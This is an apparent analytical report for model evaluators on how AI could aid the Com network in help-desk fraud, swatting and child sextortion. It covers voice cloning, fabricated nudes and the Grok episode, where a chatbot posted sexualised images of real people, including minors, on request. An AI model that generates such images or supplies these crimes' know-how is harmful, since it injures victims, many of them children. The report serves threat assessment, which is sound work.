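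Attackers need to dox a target only when it is a private person, since places like hotels and police departments have public addresses. For someone who works from home, the address may be the hardest thing for an attacker to get, so keeping it private is a defender's earliest chance to stop the attack. Streamers are especially exposed. IBTimes UK's *'Thank You for Not Trashing the Room!'* (2026) reports that a British streamer known as Tyrone said someone had doxed and swatted him during a live broadcast, which showed armed police searching his room. A victim's own broadcast can give the caller the kind of audience that Dare's montages provided.

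Once the caller has an address, they mainly need a believable voice and the nerve to make the call. The emergency operator can stop the hoax by recognising it, and officers can stop it by checking the report before they force a door. But neither can safely ignore a call about hostages, so this defence will always be partial.

Investigations are slow. The FBI alerted South Wales Police to Dare in 2019, when he was about 19, and a court sentenced him seven years later. Police reached Flowers much sooner. In October 2023, they went to his home with a notice to stop making hoax emergency calls and offered to help him use his skills legally. He declined, and less than a year later he was inside TfL's network. Swatting can therefore be an early sign of more serious crime, which a police visit does not always prevent.

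### Sextortion of a minor

Sextortion begins with access to a child, which young offenders often have through games and social media. The offender then needs enough of the child's trust to obtain a first image. After that, the crime depends on fear, so the offender benefits from knowing who the child's family and friends are and where the child lives.

Beau-Jack Mensforth, from Sunderland, was one of the leaders of a group in the Com. According to the prosecutors' account, reprinted in Powell's *Man jailed for offending related to Com Network*, members entered into online relationships with vulnerable girls to get indecent images. They then threatened to expose the images, release personal information or swat the girls unless they sent more or harmed themselves. Doxing and swatting, which are crimes in their own right, are thus also a means of controlling victims.

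Northumbria Police received information about Mensforth in October 2023, when he was 16 or 17, and seized his phone. He told officers the following month that his main role was to recruit leaders, whom the group would then teach to extort girls. Two phones that police seized later contained threats to girls who had refused to cooperate. In September 2026, he pleaded guilty to 17 charges, including three of blackmail and one of taking part in an organised crime group. On 27 November, aged 20, he received 14 and a half years in custody. *British man sentenced to more than 14 years* (Otto, 2026) ranks this among the longest sentences in Britain for offences related to the Com.

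The prosecutors' statement gives no number of victims, but a count is available for another case. CyberScoop reports that Justin Swaddle, while still a minor, coerced children in several countries with threats tied to their personal information. He had 117 victims and received a two-year sentence in August 2026. Winning trust takes time, but this evidently limits offenders less than one might expect, even when they don't use AI to write their messages.

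A platform or a parent can interrupt the crime before the offender has an image. After that, the best chance to stop it comes when the victim tells someone. A threat of exposure works partly because the child believes everyone will blame her, and an adult who responds calmly can weaken that belief. A calm response doesn't remove the threat to send armed police to her home, so the family may also need to warn the police. In this case, police intervened only after they received information about the offender, and three years passed before the sentence.

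### What members can buy, borrow or learn

Members can often get an input they lack from someone else. According to the FBI, members of Hacker Com often sell technical services and can use services that convert stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money. Some subgroups sell swatting, usually for cryptocurrency. The FBI's notice on In Real Life Com describes price lists for acts of violence, from brick throwing to shootings.

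The groups that broke into T-Mobile also sold SIM swaps. They offered to move any of the company's numbers to a new device, and one posted a list of prices. Buyers didn't need to be persuasive on the phone or know the company's systems. Krebs also describes a service that sold fraudulent "emergency data requests", in which hackers use compromised police or government email accounts to demand users' details from technology companies. The hackers claim that someone's life is at risk and that the request cannot wait for a court order. Companies can cut off this source of information for doxing by confirming such requests through a separate channel.

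Some groups also divide the work by risk. Krebs reports that Scattered Spider has long recruited minors for its riskiest activities, and that many of its core members joined in their early teens through games such as Roblox and Minecraft. Those core members have since had years of practice at deceiving people. Markovic (2026), in *The Com recruiter who helped train others to terrorize young girls jailed*, quotes a prosecutor who said Mensforth had admitted helping to "recruit and train others". A newcomer's lack of skill may therefore be temporary, and the FBI describes people who first join In Real Life Com, befriend hackers, learn from them and then begin hacking themselves.

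These services mostly remove the need for skill, but the people who use them need money and trustworthy accomplices, and accomplices in the Com are often unreliable. In March 2022, the leader of Lapsus$ published Jubair's real name and phone number in a public chat room. Some group leaders swat members who disobey, or those members' families. Dealings between members also leave evidence. Seized chat logs and financial records from the Canadian swatting case led investigators to Dare.

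An evaluator should therefore compare a model with a paid SIM swapper or a friend who will make the call for free, as well as with a search engine. Even a model that only matches such an accomplice may save the member money and remove the risk of the accomplice cheating or exposing them. A test that only measures whether the model's answer is correct would miss this uplift.

### Where AI could loosen the limits

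The table below is inferred from how these crimes work and does not record observed uses of AI. AI would probably help most with technical work, because a break-in on the scale of TfL's needed skills that few members have. An agent that could do this work would let a good caller attack a company without first finding a good hacker. A synthetic voice would help members who speak poor English or sound too young, but would help fluent, practised callers less. In sextortion, a fabricated image could let an offender skip the slow stage of winning a child's trust.

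Other limits depend on the defender's decisions. A more convincing voice won't help a caller get a password reset from a company that does resets only in person, as TfL did after the attack.

| Chain and stage | Limiting input | Where AI could matter | Where it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Account takeover:** researching a target | Information | Sorting public and leaked data | Replacing details that are neither public nor for sale |
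| Getting a number moved or a password reset | A convincing voice or an insider | Helping a weak speaker sound credible | Satisfying a check that must happen in person |
| Moving through the network | Technical skill and time | Explaining or carrying out technical work | Keeping a connection that the defender has physically cut |
| Collecting money | A way to cash out | Giving advice | Providing a trustworthy buyer or money launderer |
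| **Doxing and swatting:** finding an address | Information | Connecting scattered details | Adding anything when the target is a public building |
| Making the call | A believable voice and nerve | Speaking in the caller's place | Removing the legal risk |
| Getting armed police to act | The operator's and officers's belief | Making the call more believable | Preventing officers from checking the report at the scene |
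| **Sextortion:** reaching a child and winning trust | Access, time and trust | Keeping up conversations with many children | Opening a platform account that the platform has blocked |
| Obtaining a first image | The victim's trust | Fabricating an image instead | Undoing a child's decision to tell an adult |
| Making threats | Personal information and willingness to cause suffering | Finding details that make a threat credible | Supplying the wish to hurt a child |

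## What synthetic voices change

Help-desk fraud and swatting both depend on a voice that the person answering the phone will believe, and software can now supply one. How much this helps an offender depends mainly on whether the caller has to answer questions and whether the listener knows the person the caller claims to be.

### How cloning and live conversation work

Voice cloning software reduces a recording of the target to a speaker representation, a list of numbers that captures how the person sounds regardless of what they are saying. A speech generator uses that list to turn written text into audio in the person's voice. A related technique, voice conversion, changes the voice in someone else's speech to the target's while keeping the words.

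A voice can be cloned from a short sample of speech. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two recorded responses each. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used about four minutes of speech per person.

In the usual design for a live voice agent, speech recognition turns the other person's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech generator reads it aloud. The delays add up, and a two-second pause after every question sounds odd because people normally start answering each other within a fraction of a second. Developers shorten the wait by starting the speech generator before the language model has finished its reply, or by using a single model that takes in speech and produces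 speech. Delay is less of a problem with voice conversion because a human listens and decides what to say.

### Three uses that differ in difficulty

The easiest use of a synthetic voice is a recorded message, because its maker can discard bad attempts and delay doesn't matter. However, a recording can't answer questions. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of American voters received a recording in an imitation of President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in a primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a magician made the audio for $150.

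A live call in a disguised voice is harder because the caller has to respond. But the voice only has to suit the role, for example by sounding adult, and doesn't need to match a particular person's. A person or an AI agent can decide what to say.

The hardest use of a synthetic voice is a live call imitating a particular person. The imitation has to be convincing at conversational speed, perhaps to a listener who knows the person well, and a clone doesn't supply that person's memories or habits of speech. Imitating a particular person can still pay very well. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that a lawyer's cloned voice and a fake WhatsApp identity helped trigger $108 million in transfers from the bank Fideuram. Nothing links that fraud to the Com.

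### Whether listeners can tell

Researchers usually test listeners by playing them clips and asking whether each voice is real. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran the largest such experiment, an online game that repeated a smaller 2021 study and collected 35,532 judgments. The table compares both studies with an experiment by Barrington and colleagues that used the same question.

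| Study | Listeners | Fake voices | Fakes mistaken for real | Real voices mistaken for fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 study, as reported by Müller and Choong | 472 | 13 older systems | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Clones from one commercial service | 39.2% | 32.6% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 systems, old and new | 28.8% | 35.9% |

Guessing would produce 50% errors, so these listeners could hear some difference, but not enough to rely on. Error rates also varied widely across the 138 systems. Listeners missed 38.7% of the fakes from commercial services, which are probably the easiest for a teenager to use, but only about a quarter of those from some other types of system.

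In a much smaller experiment, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026, *Can You Tell It's AI?*) played 16 clips of opening lines from scam calls to 22 people, who got 62.5% of their answers wrong. That is worse than guessing, which would have been wrong about half the time. The clips contained only two human speakers and two synthetic voices, and the humans were reading scripts with every "um" written in. The result may have more to do with those four voices than with synthetic speech in general.

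Some widely repeated claims go further than the experiments. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, the computer scientist Lyu (2025) wrote that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". This is Lyu's own judgement, and the article cites no listening test for it. Lyu also wrote that some large retailers receive more than 1,000 AI scam calls a day but named no source, so the figure can't support an estimate. Research papers can mislead too. Bhatti and colleagues say a 2023 experiment by Mai and colleagues found accuracy close to chance, while Müller and Choong give its result as 73%. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) gives the same figure for an experiment in English and Mandarin, and adds that hearing examples of fakes first helped only slightly.

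Lavan and colleagues tested 50 people in each of two experiments and found that voice clones could sound as real as human recordings. Listeners also rated AI voices as more dominant than human ones, and some AI voices as more trustworthy. These impressions matter to a fraudster too.

#### Phone lines and suspicious listeners

None of these experiments reproduced an ordinary phone call. Barrington and colleagues used high-quality audio, and Lavan and colleagues removed background noise and breaths. Phone lines discard part of the sound, which probably hides some of a fake's flaws, but there is little direct evidence of how much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) found 12 papers on how well people recognise fake audio. It lists four main factors that such studies consider (the listener, the speaker, the words and the synthesis), and the phone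 line is not among them. A bad line may also make a genuine caller sound fake, since Müller and Choong cite research in which preconceptions about noise and accents misled listeners.

Whether listeners suspect a fake matters at least as much. In a separate experiment, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked only whether the same person was speaking. They didn't mention AI, which put listeners closer to the position of someone who answers the phone with no reason to expect a fake. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes when the clips came from two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

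Warning people about fake voices can make them distrust real ones. Between 2021 and 2026, listeners became no better at catching fakes, but they mistook many more real voices for fakes. Müller and Choong attribute this to growing distrust of genuine speech. Different recordings may explain part of the change, since at least one collection of real speech they used is newer than the 2021 study. Practice with immediate feedback raised accuracy only from 67% in players' first five rounds to 71% after 15.

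With these error rates, judging voices by ear would be a poor check for a help desk. If one caller in 1,000 used a synthetic voice and staff did as well as the players in the 2026 game, they would catch the fake caller about seven times in ten but also suspect about 359 of the 999 callers with real voices. The check would also give them no reason to suspect a fraudster who used their own voice.

### Help-desk fraud

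Help-desk fraud needs a calm, convincing caller who can answer questions from staff, which a recorded message can't do. Cloning a particular employee's voice often adds little, since staff at an outsourced desk have probably never heard that employee speak. Cloning matters more in a small company, or when the caller poses as a well-known executive. For most of these frauds, a live call in a suitable disguised voice would be enough. Besides hiding a caller's youth, an AI agent could speak for someone too nervous to call and make many calls at once.

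#### Evidence that the groups use voice agents

*ShinyHunters Calling* (Büyükkaya, 2025), an analysis for the security firm EclecticIQ, makes the most direct claim that Com-linked groups already use AI voice agents. It reports that ShinyHunters members used commercial AI calling platforms whose agents adapt what they say to the victim's answers. Its evidence for these calls is a diagram and screenshots of one platform's features, with no recording or victim's account. It also quotes the group's leader as saying that members of Scattered Spider made all the phishing calls, and reports that the leader picked recruits for proven skill on the phone. Those recruits could have been running AI agents, but a group that had successfully automated its calls would have less need for talented callers.

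Büyükkaya's account of simpler automation is easier to accept. Some members pay for services that phone people with an automated message asking them to press a key. Many companies also use automated messages, so a robotic voice may not make the victim suspicious.

#### The offer to women

Five months after that analysis, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters were advertising for human callers. *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women* (Miller-Osborn, 2026) describes a post that the security firm Dataminr found on a public Telegram board on 22 February 2026. The group offered women $500 to $1,000 upfront for each call to a help desk and promised them a script. Miller-Osborn infers that the group wanted female voices because staff may have learned to expect a different kind of attacker.

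If that inference is right, the offer is some evidence against the usefulness of synthetic voices at the time. Software can produce a female voice for far less than $500, so the group apparently expected a real woman to do better on a live call. She could improvise, and she wouldn't pause unnaturally before each answer.

The price does not show that human callers were much better than voice agents. Büyükkaya reports that ShinyHunters made seven-figure extortion demands. If a successful call leads to a payment of $1 million, a caller who costs $1,000 is worth hiring even if she is only a tenth of a percentage point more likely than a voice agent to secure it.

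The group may also have had reasons unrelated to voice quality. Hiring someone to follow a script may be more convenient than setting up and testing an agent. It also passes some of the risk to the recruit, whose voice may be recorded. In September 2026, Dutch police released the real voice of a caller who had deceived a support agent at the telecoms company Odido, and asked the public to help identify them. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the breach exposed the personal information of more than six million people. A synthetic voice would give police less to publish, so such appeals may give callers a reason to start using one.

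The post also does not prove that the group hired or paid anyone. It may have been partly publicity, which these groups enjoy. It is best read as weak evidence that the group still found human callers useful in February 2026.

#### Later evidence from 2026

Other reports from 2026 also describe people making the calls. Silent Push's *Special Alert* calls a campaign by the same alliance against more than 100 organisations "human-led" and contrasts it with standard automated attacks. In November, IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) summarised research by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It says that attacks by groups tied to the Com accelerated sharply around August and that callers phoned employees while posing as IT support, but it does not mention synthetic voices.

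This makes widespread use of voice agents in these campaigns less likely but doesn't rule it out. Investigators often reconstruct an attack from login records, which cannot show whether the caller was human. The rise in attacks since August is not evidence of automation, because Unit 42 identified two new groups of attackers in September, and more human callers would also increase attacks.

Criminals elsewhere do use voice agents. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* (2026) describes agents that phone people whose devices have been stolen, pose as Apple Support and ask for passcodes and login codes. These calls are probably easier to automate than calls to a trained help desk, because the victims want their devices back and the conversation is fairly predictable. Automated callers have also obtained sensitive information in tests, at what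 Bhatti and colleagues call "substantial rates". Members of the Com could therefore plausibly use agents for some calls, though there is little evidence that they already do.

### Swatting

The evidence of synthetic speech is much better for swatting. In 2023, Vice investigated a swatter known as Torswats, who sold hoax calls through Telegram and charged $75 to close a school. Torswats had posted 35 recordings of calls, and all but two appeared to use a synthetic voice. The caller answered operators' questions in close to real time, so the calls were live. Police in Dubuque, Iowa, confirmed that the calls about a local high school, which went into lockdown, used a synthetic voice. Prosecutors charged a 16-year-old with making a terrorist threat for allegedly ordering those calls.

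Torswats was also a teenager. The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion*, identifies him as a 17-year-old from Lancaster, California, and attributes more than 375 swatting, hoax and threat calls to him between August 2022 and January 2024. It is unclear how many of these used a synthetic voice. Filion pleaded guilty to making four threatening calls, including one to a religious institution in Florida, and was sentenced to 48 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice said that he acted "for both profit and recreation". He closely resembles the Com's young swatters, but these records don't establish that he was a member, so his case is safer to treat as evidence about a comparable offender.

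How he produced the voice is also uncertain, as Vice could not establish whether he used AI or an older kind of speech program. *YouTube, Discord, and Lord of the Rings Led Police to a Teen*, a WIRED article, reports that accounts linked to Filion had searched for "Text to speech", which fits either explanation. The voice sounded artificial to Vice's reporters, but the school locked down anyway. This crime evidently did not require a realistic voice in 2023, perhaps because an operator can't safely dismiss a bomb threat from a caller who sounds strange.

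The synthetic voice probably did more to save Filion effort and hide his own voice than to make the crime possible. In an online post in January 2023, he dated his first swatting to two or three years earlier, when he was in his early teens, and he later claimed to have made another call in his own voice. Investigators still caught him by following account records from Discord and Google to a home internet connection in Lancaster. The same software could matter more to a teenager who is more nervous or whose voice sounds childish. Cloning a particular person's voice would add almost nothing, because the operator doesn't know the caller.

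Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reported in November that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects to make their calls believable. Sound effects could give a lone caller the background noise of an emergency. But the voice is only one of the clues that can expose a hoax. In a 2026 notice about coordinated swatting, the FBI lists the use of internet phone numbers against multiple victims or locations as a warning sign, which would apply whether or not the voice was real.

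### Threats to families

Offenders have the clearest reason to copy a particular person's voice when they threaten a family. They want a parent or child to believe that a relative is in danger, and a few seconds of a familiar voice in distress may be enough. The copied voice doesn't need to hold a conversation, because a human caller can make the threats while a recording plays in the background. The offender therefore gets much of the benefit of imitating a particular person with the easiest of the three techniques.

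Synthetic voices can send police after an innocent person. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) describes a woman in Lawrence, Kansas, who received a call from her mother's phone number and heard what sounded like her mother in the background. The caller claimed that someone was threatening her mother with a gun. The woman called 911, and officers tracked the phone and stopped a car before learning that the call was a hoax. In ordinary swatting, an operator may notice that the caller is lying, but this woman believed what she told 911.

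The AI Incident Database records an alleged AI kidnapping call to a family in Boone County, Missouri, in July 2026, which the sheriff's office also described as a swatting incident. The case has no known link to the Com. It is hard to prove that such a call used a cloned voice, because a frightened relative may mistake a stranger's crying for a familiar voice, and fraudsters staged fake kidnappings long before cloning was available.

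The listening experiments tested strangers, so they are a poor guide to how well families would detect a fake voice. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better, which should help her notice a bad imitation, but she is also afraid during the call and may hear only a few words. Members of the Com already have reasons to imitate voices. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters harass, threaten and swat executives and their families to make companies pay. Members who coerce children may also have hours of recorded calls with a victim, so they would rarely lack a sample of her voice.

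## What synthetic sexual images change

Sextortion used to require a real intimate image. The offender had to persuade the victim to send one, as Mensforth's group did, or steal one. An offender can now make a fake one from an ordinary photograph on a public social media profile, and so can threaten a child who has never sent anyone an intimate image.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender fabricated one. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the offenders then used the fake to demand real explicit images. Training for police and teachers has changed accordingly, and NCJTC's *The Urgent State of Sextortion* (2026) defines the crime as using images that are "real, stolen, or AI-generated".

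Even with a fabricated image, the offender still needs a way to reach the child and an audience whose opinion the child fears.

### Why so little skill is needed

Developers train image generators on huge numbers of captioned pictures to produce new pictures that match a written description. Many generators can also redraw part of a photograph while keeping the face recognisable. The user needs no drawing or photo-editing skill.

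If a general model cannot depict a particular person or subject convincingly, someone can adapt it by training it further on a small set of pictures. This takes far less computing power than building a model because it changes or adds only a small fraction of the parameters. It takes some technical skill, but only one person needs that skill, because they can share the adapted model as a file or run it on a website where customers only upload a photograph. In Zhang's taxonomy, the person who adapts the model belongs in tier S4 for technical sophistication, while the website's customers need only S1.

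The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and gets it removed, has identified subscription platforms that offer ready-made models of this kind. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* also warns that widely available "nudifying" tools can produce a compromising image of anyone "with minimal effort". Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). The few who admitted making fake nudes had found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media.

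Open-weight models make synthetic sexual images hard to police because their developers cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies. Authorities can close a website, but another operator can open a new one with the same model. The images are also hard to detect because platforms recognise abuse images by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones, and a newly fabricated image is not on the list until someone reports it. If an offender sends it only to the victim, a hotline may never learn that it exists.

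### Three groups of offenders

Statistics on AI and child sexual abuse often merge three groups. Sextortion rings want money, often from teenage boys. Some pupils make fake nudes of classmates, whether or not they demand anything. Members of the Com, including 764, want control over victims and status among peers. The best recent figures on each group come from NCMEC (2026), Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, which covers reports to the organisation's national tip line.

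| Group | Best figure for 2025 | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Sextortion for money | More than 50,000 reports to NCMEC, or 137 a day | Whether the image was real or fabricated |
| Pupils who fake nudes of classmates | 4% of US teens told Thorn that someone had made a fake nude of them, and 2% had made one of someone else | Whether the people involved were classmates |
| Com and 764 members | More than 3,000 reports to NCMEC of "sadistic online exploitation" | Whether the offender belonged to a network or used AI |

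#### Sextortion for money

Reports of financial sextortion rose from more than 36,000 in 2024 to more than 50,000 in 2025. Most came from technology companies, so the increase partly depends on how well those companies detect the crime.

British data come closer to showing how often fabricated images are involved. Report Remove, a helpline run by the IWF and the counselling service Childline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. The helpline received 1,894 reports in 2025, according to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, and analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 1,175 of them. Of the confirmed reports, 394 involved sextortion, and 98% of those came from boys. Of all reports, 21% involved imagery the IWF classes as faked. These two counts do not show how many children offenders extorted with fabricated images.

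Reports of suspected fakes and of sextortion both rose in 2026. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures are based on what the child believed, and "faked" includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Sextortion reports in the first half of 2026 also passed the total for 2025, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

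More children now know about the helpline, which probably explains part of the growth in reports. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) found that sextortion also grew as a share of confirmed reports, from 23% in 2024 to 34% in 2025, which greater awareness does not so easily explain. AI is one possible explanation. Another is an increase in the older method of extortion, which the helpline's analysts still describe, in which offenders pose as a peer, propose an exchange of nudes and then demand money.

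The IWF's better-known figures count AI imagery that its analysts find online. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI images and videos in 2025, up 14% on 2024. Videos account for the whole increase, rising from 13 to 3,443. The figures imply that still images, which matter more for sextortion, fell from about 7,000 to 4,586, which was 1% of all the abuse images the IWF recorded that year.

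Still images then rose sharply. In October 2026, the IWF announced that it had found more in six months than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 for the six months and 4,512 for 2025, although the 2025 figure is slightly lower than the one in the IWF's own annual data. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images found in 2025, but boys made nearly all the sextortion reports, so the images found online are a poor guide to how often offenders use fabricated images for extortion.

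#### Pupils and classmates

In late 2025, Thorn asked 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 about fake nudes. About 26 of them (4%) said someone had made a fake nude of them, and about 13 (2%) said they had made one of someone else. In Thorn's survey a year earlier, 6% of teens said they were victims and 10% said they knew a victim. The drop from 6% to 4% is weak evidence of a decline, because the numbers are small and Thorn recruits from panels of volunteers. In the later survey, boys were more likely than girls to report being victims (5% against 2%). This is the reverse of the pattern in the imagery the IWF finds online, but with so few respondents the gap may be due to chance.

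NCMEC is tracking cases across the US in which pupils use nudifying apps on their peers, but it does not give a total. By the end of 2025 it knew of more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse imagery. In many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them, which could mean a relative or teacher as well as a classmate. Adults also target people they know. Prosecutors in Brooklyn have charged two men with posting thousands of fabricated sexual images and videos. The alleged victims included celebrities, elected officials and the men's own acquaintances, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*).

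For someone evaluating a model, the pupils are the most informative group to compare with the Com's newcomers. They are the same age, and some of them make these images, apparently without needing criminal contacts. Because this evidence comes from comparable offenders outside the Com, it shows that a typical newcomer could make such images too, but not that many do.

#### Com and 764 members

NCMEC's 3,000 reports of sadistic online exploitation are the closest available count of the harm that 764 and similar groups do to children. The number rose by more than 125% in 2025, but NCMEC attributes most of the rise to better reporting by companies. There were about 16 times as many reports of financial sextortion, so any trend in total sextortion reports mostly reflects the rings that want money.

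Thorn's survey gives a rough idea of how often offenders demand something other than money. Its question about sextortion covered real and fake images, and 4% of those aged 9 to 17 said it had happened to them. Of these, 36% said the offender had demanded more sexual images, 16% said money, and 14% said self-harm. Fewer than 50 children answered the question about demands, so the last figure represents only about six, and the survey does not show who the offenders were. Still, an evaluation limited to demands for money would miss much of what these children described.

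### How Amazon's reports inflate the AI totals

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. This is the largest figure in circulation, but most of those reports did not involve anyone making an image.

| Type of AI-linked report in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports about training data | 1.1 million |
| Other reports of abuse material in training data | More than 12,000 |
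| Users who made or possessed AI abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Users who tried to make it by uploading a file and writing a request | More than 30,000 |
| Users who put an abuse file into an AI system without a written request | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| Reports that did not make clear how the user had used AI | More than 133,000 |

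Amazon had scanned data it collected to train its models. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, says all of Amazon's reports flagged matches with known abuse imagery of real victims. The company told Bloomberg that none of the material was AI-generated. The reports contained no information to help investigators find an offender or a victim. Bloomberg's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, calling the volume "an outlier".

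NCMEC counts about 182,000 reports in which offenders possessed, made or tried to make AI abuse material, so the headline total is about eight times too high as a measure of that behaviour. Even the smaller figure is a poor measure of sextortion, because most of those reports concern people who put existing abuse material into an AI system, not people who fabricated a nude from a child's ordinary photograph.

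The confusion affected public debate for months. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* (2025) announced that AI-linked reports rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Stanford CIS notes that the announcement did not explain what the reports were. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes the coverage that followed.

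The problem is real even without Amazon's reports. The other categories add up to at least 330,000 reports, nearly five times the total for 2024. Companies also fail to identify much AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted them had labelled only about 11,000.

### Grok

In early 2026, people could make synthetic sexual images by asking a mainstream chatbot. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X that edits photographs on request. In late December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to undress people in real photographs or put them in sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million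 images of all kinds between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Estimates of how many were sexualised depend on the definition. The reporters used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, which implies about three million. Its count included men and children, and people in swimwear or underwear.

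The group's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children extrapolates from 101 in its sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of images in a separate sample showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexualised, so it does not contradict the lower share in the group's sample.

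None of these estimates counts threats, and Conger and colleagues do not link the images to sextortion or to the Com. The episode matters because it removed the need for adaptation. Users needed only a photograph and a sentence, the lowest tier of technical sophistication, and did not have to find a specialised website or know that open-weight models exist. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

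Because xAI ran the model itself, it could also restrict the model after release, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done. On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. A week later, X said that Grok's public account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. But Conger and colleagues found that these limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. An extortionist would prefer that private setting, and a test of the public account alone would have missed it. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that, according to the IWF, people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

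### Evidence from inside the networks

There is little public evidence that Com members use fabricated images against children. In the clearest known case of AI-made sexual images being used inside these networks, the Snowflake group reportedly used them to harass a security researcher, not to control a child.

Court records on 764 describe coercion with real material. According to a U.S. Department of Justice affidavit about Prasan Nepal and a co-defendant, members coerced victims with intimate images obtained from them and compiled the resulting material into collections that served as "valuable currency" within the group. *Violent Extremist Network “764” Member Pleads Guilty to Sexually Exploiting Minors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, describes a member who exploited at least 10 girls between November 2024 and November 2025, when tools for fabricating images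 were already easy to find. Prosecutors attribute the blackmail to "extreme content" such as gore and abuse material.

This doesn't rule out wider use. Prosecutors have little reason to establish how a threat began if they can prove the abuse that followed, and a frightened child may not know where an image came from. More evidence may emerge from investigations of these networks. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that all 56 FBI field offices were involved in them.

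The way 764 awards status suggests that fabricated images would have a limited role in the group. Unlike a recording, a fabricated image cannot prove that a member made a real person obey, so members who want a reputation still need victims who comply. But members could use a fabricated image as the opening threat, as in the cases NCMEC describes, to coerce children who would have refused to send a first picture. AI would then increase the number of victims without replacing any of the existing abuse.

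There is even less evidence about chatbots. NCMEC's category of other AI uses includes exploitation through chat, but it does not identify which networks offenders belong to. An extortionist might use a chatbot to write messages to several children at once, but no public evidence establishes that 764's members do so.

### Whether knowing about fakes weakens the threat

Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* reports that 84% of teens consider these images harmful, most often because of emotional distress or damage to a person's reputation. However, 16% consider them "not real" and therefore not a serious issue. Fabricated nudes should indeed be much less threatening if everyone knows that software can make them, because a victim can dismiss the image as fake. But these are the opinions of teenagers in general, few of whom have been victims.

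Report Remove provides evidence about actual victims. The children who made its 420 reports in early 2026 already suspected that the imagery was fake, but they still asked for help. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the charity that runs Childline, said that children who contact the service about fabricated images are often "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn". Only worried children contact a helpline, so this evidence cannot show how many others ignored a fake, but it does show that many children are distressed even when they know an image is fake.

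The threat of sharing a fake nude depends on what other people will think. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 13% of teens were unsure whether they had ever seen a fake nude of another young person, so a victim cannot count on classmates to recognise one. Some would blame the victim anyway. When asked who is at fault if someone's nude image gets out, 35% of minors wholly or mainly blamed the person in it, down from 49% in 2019.

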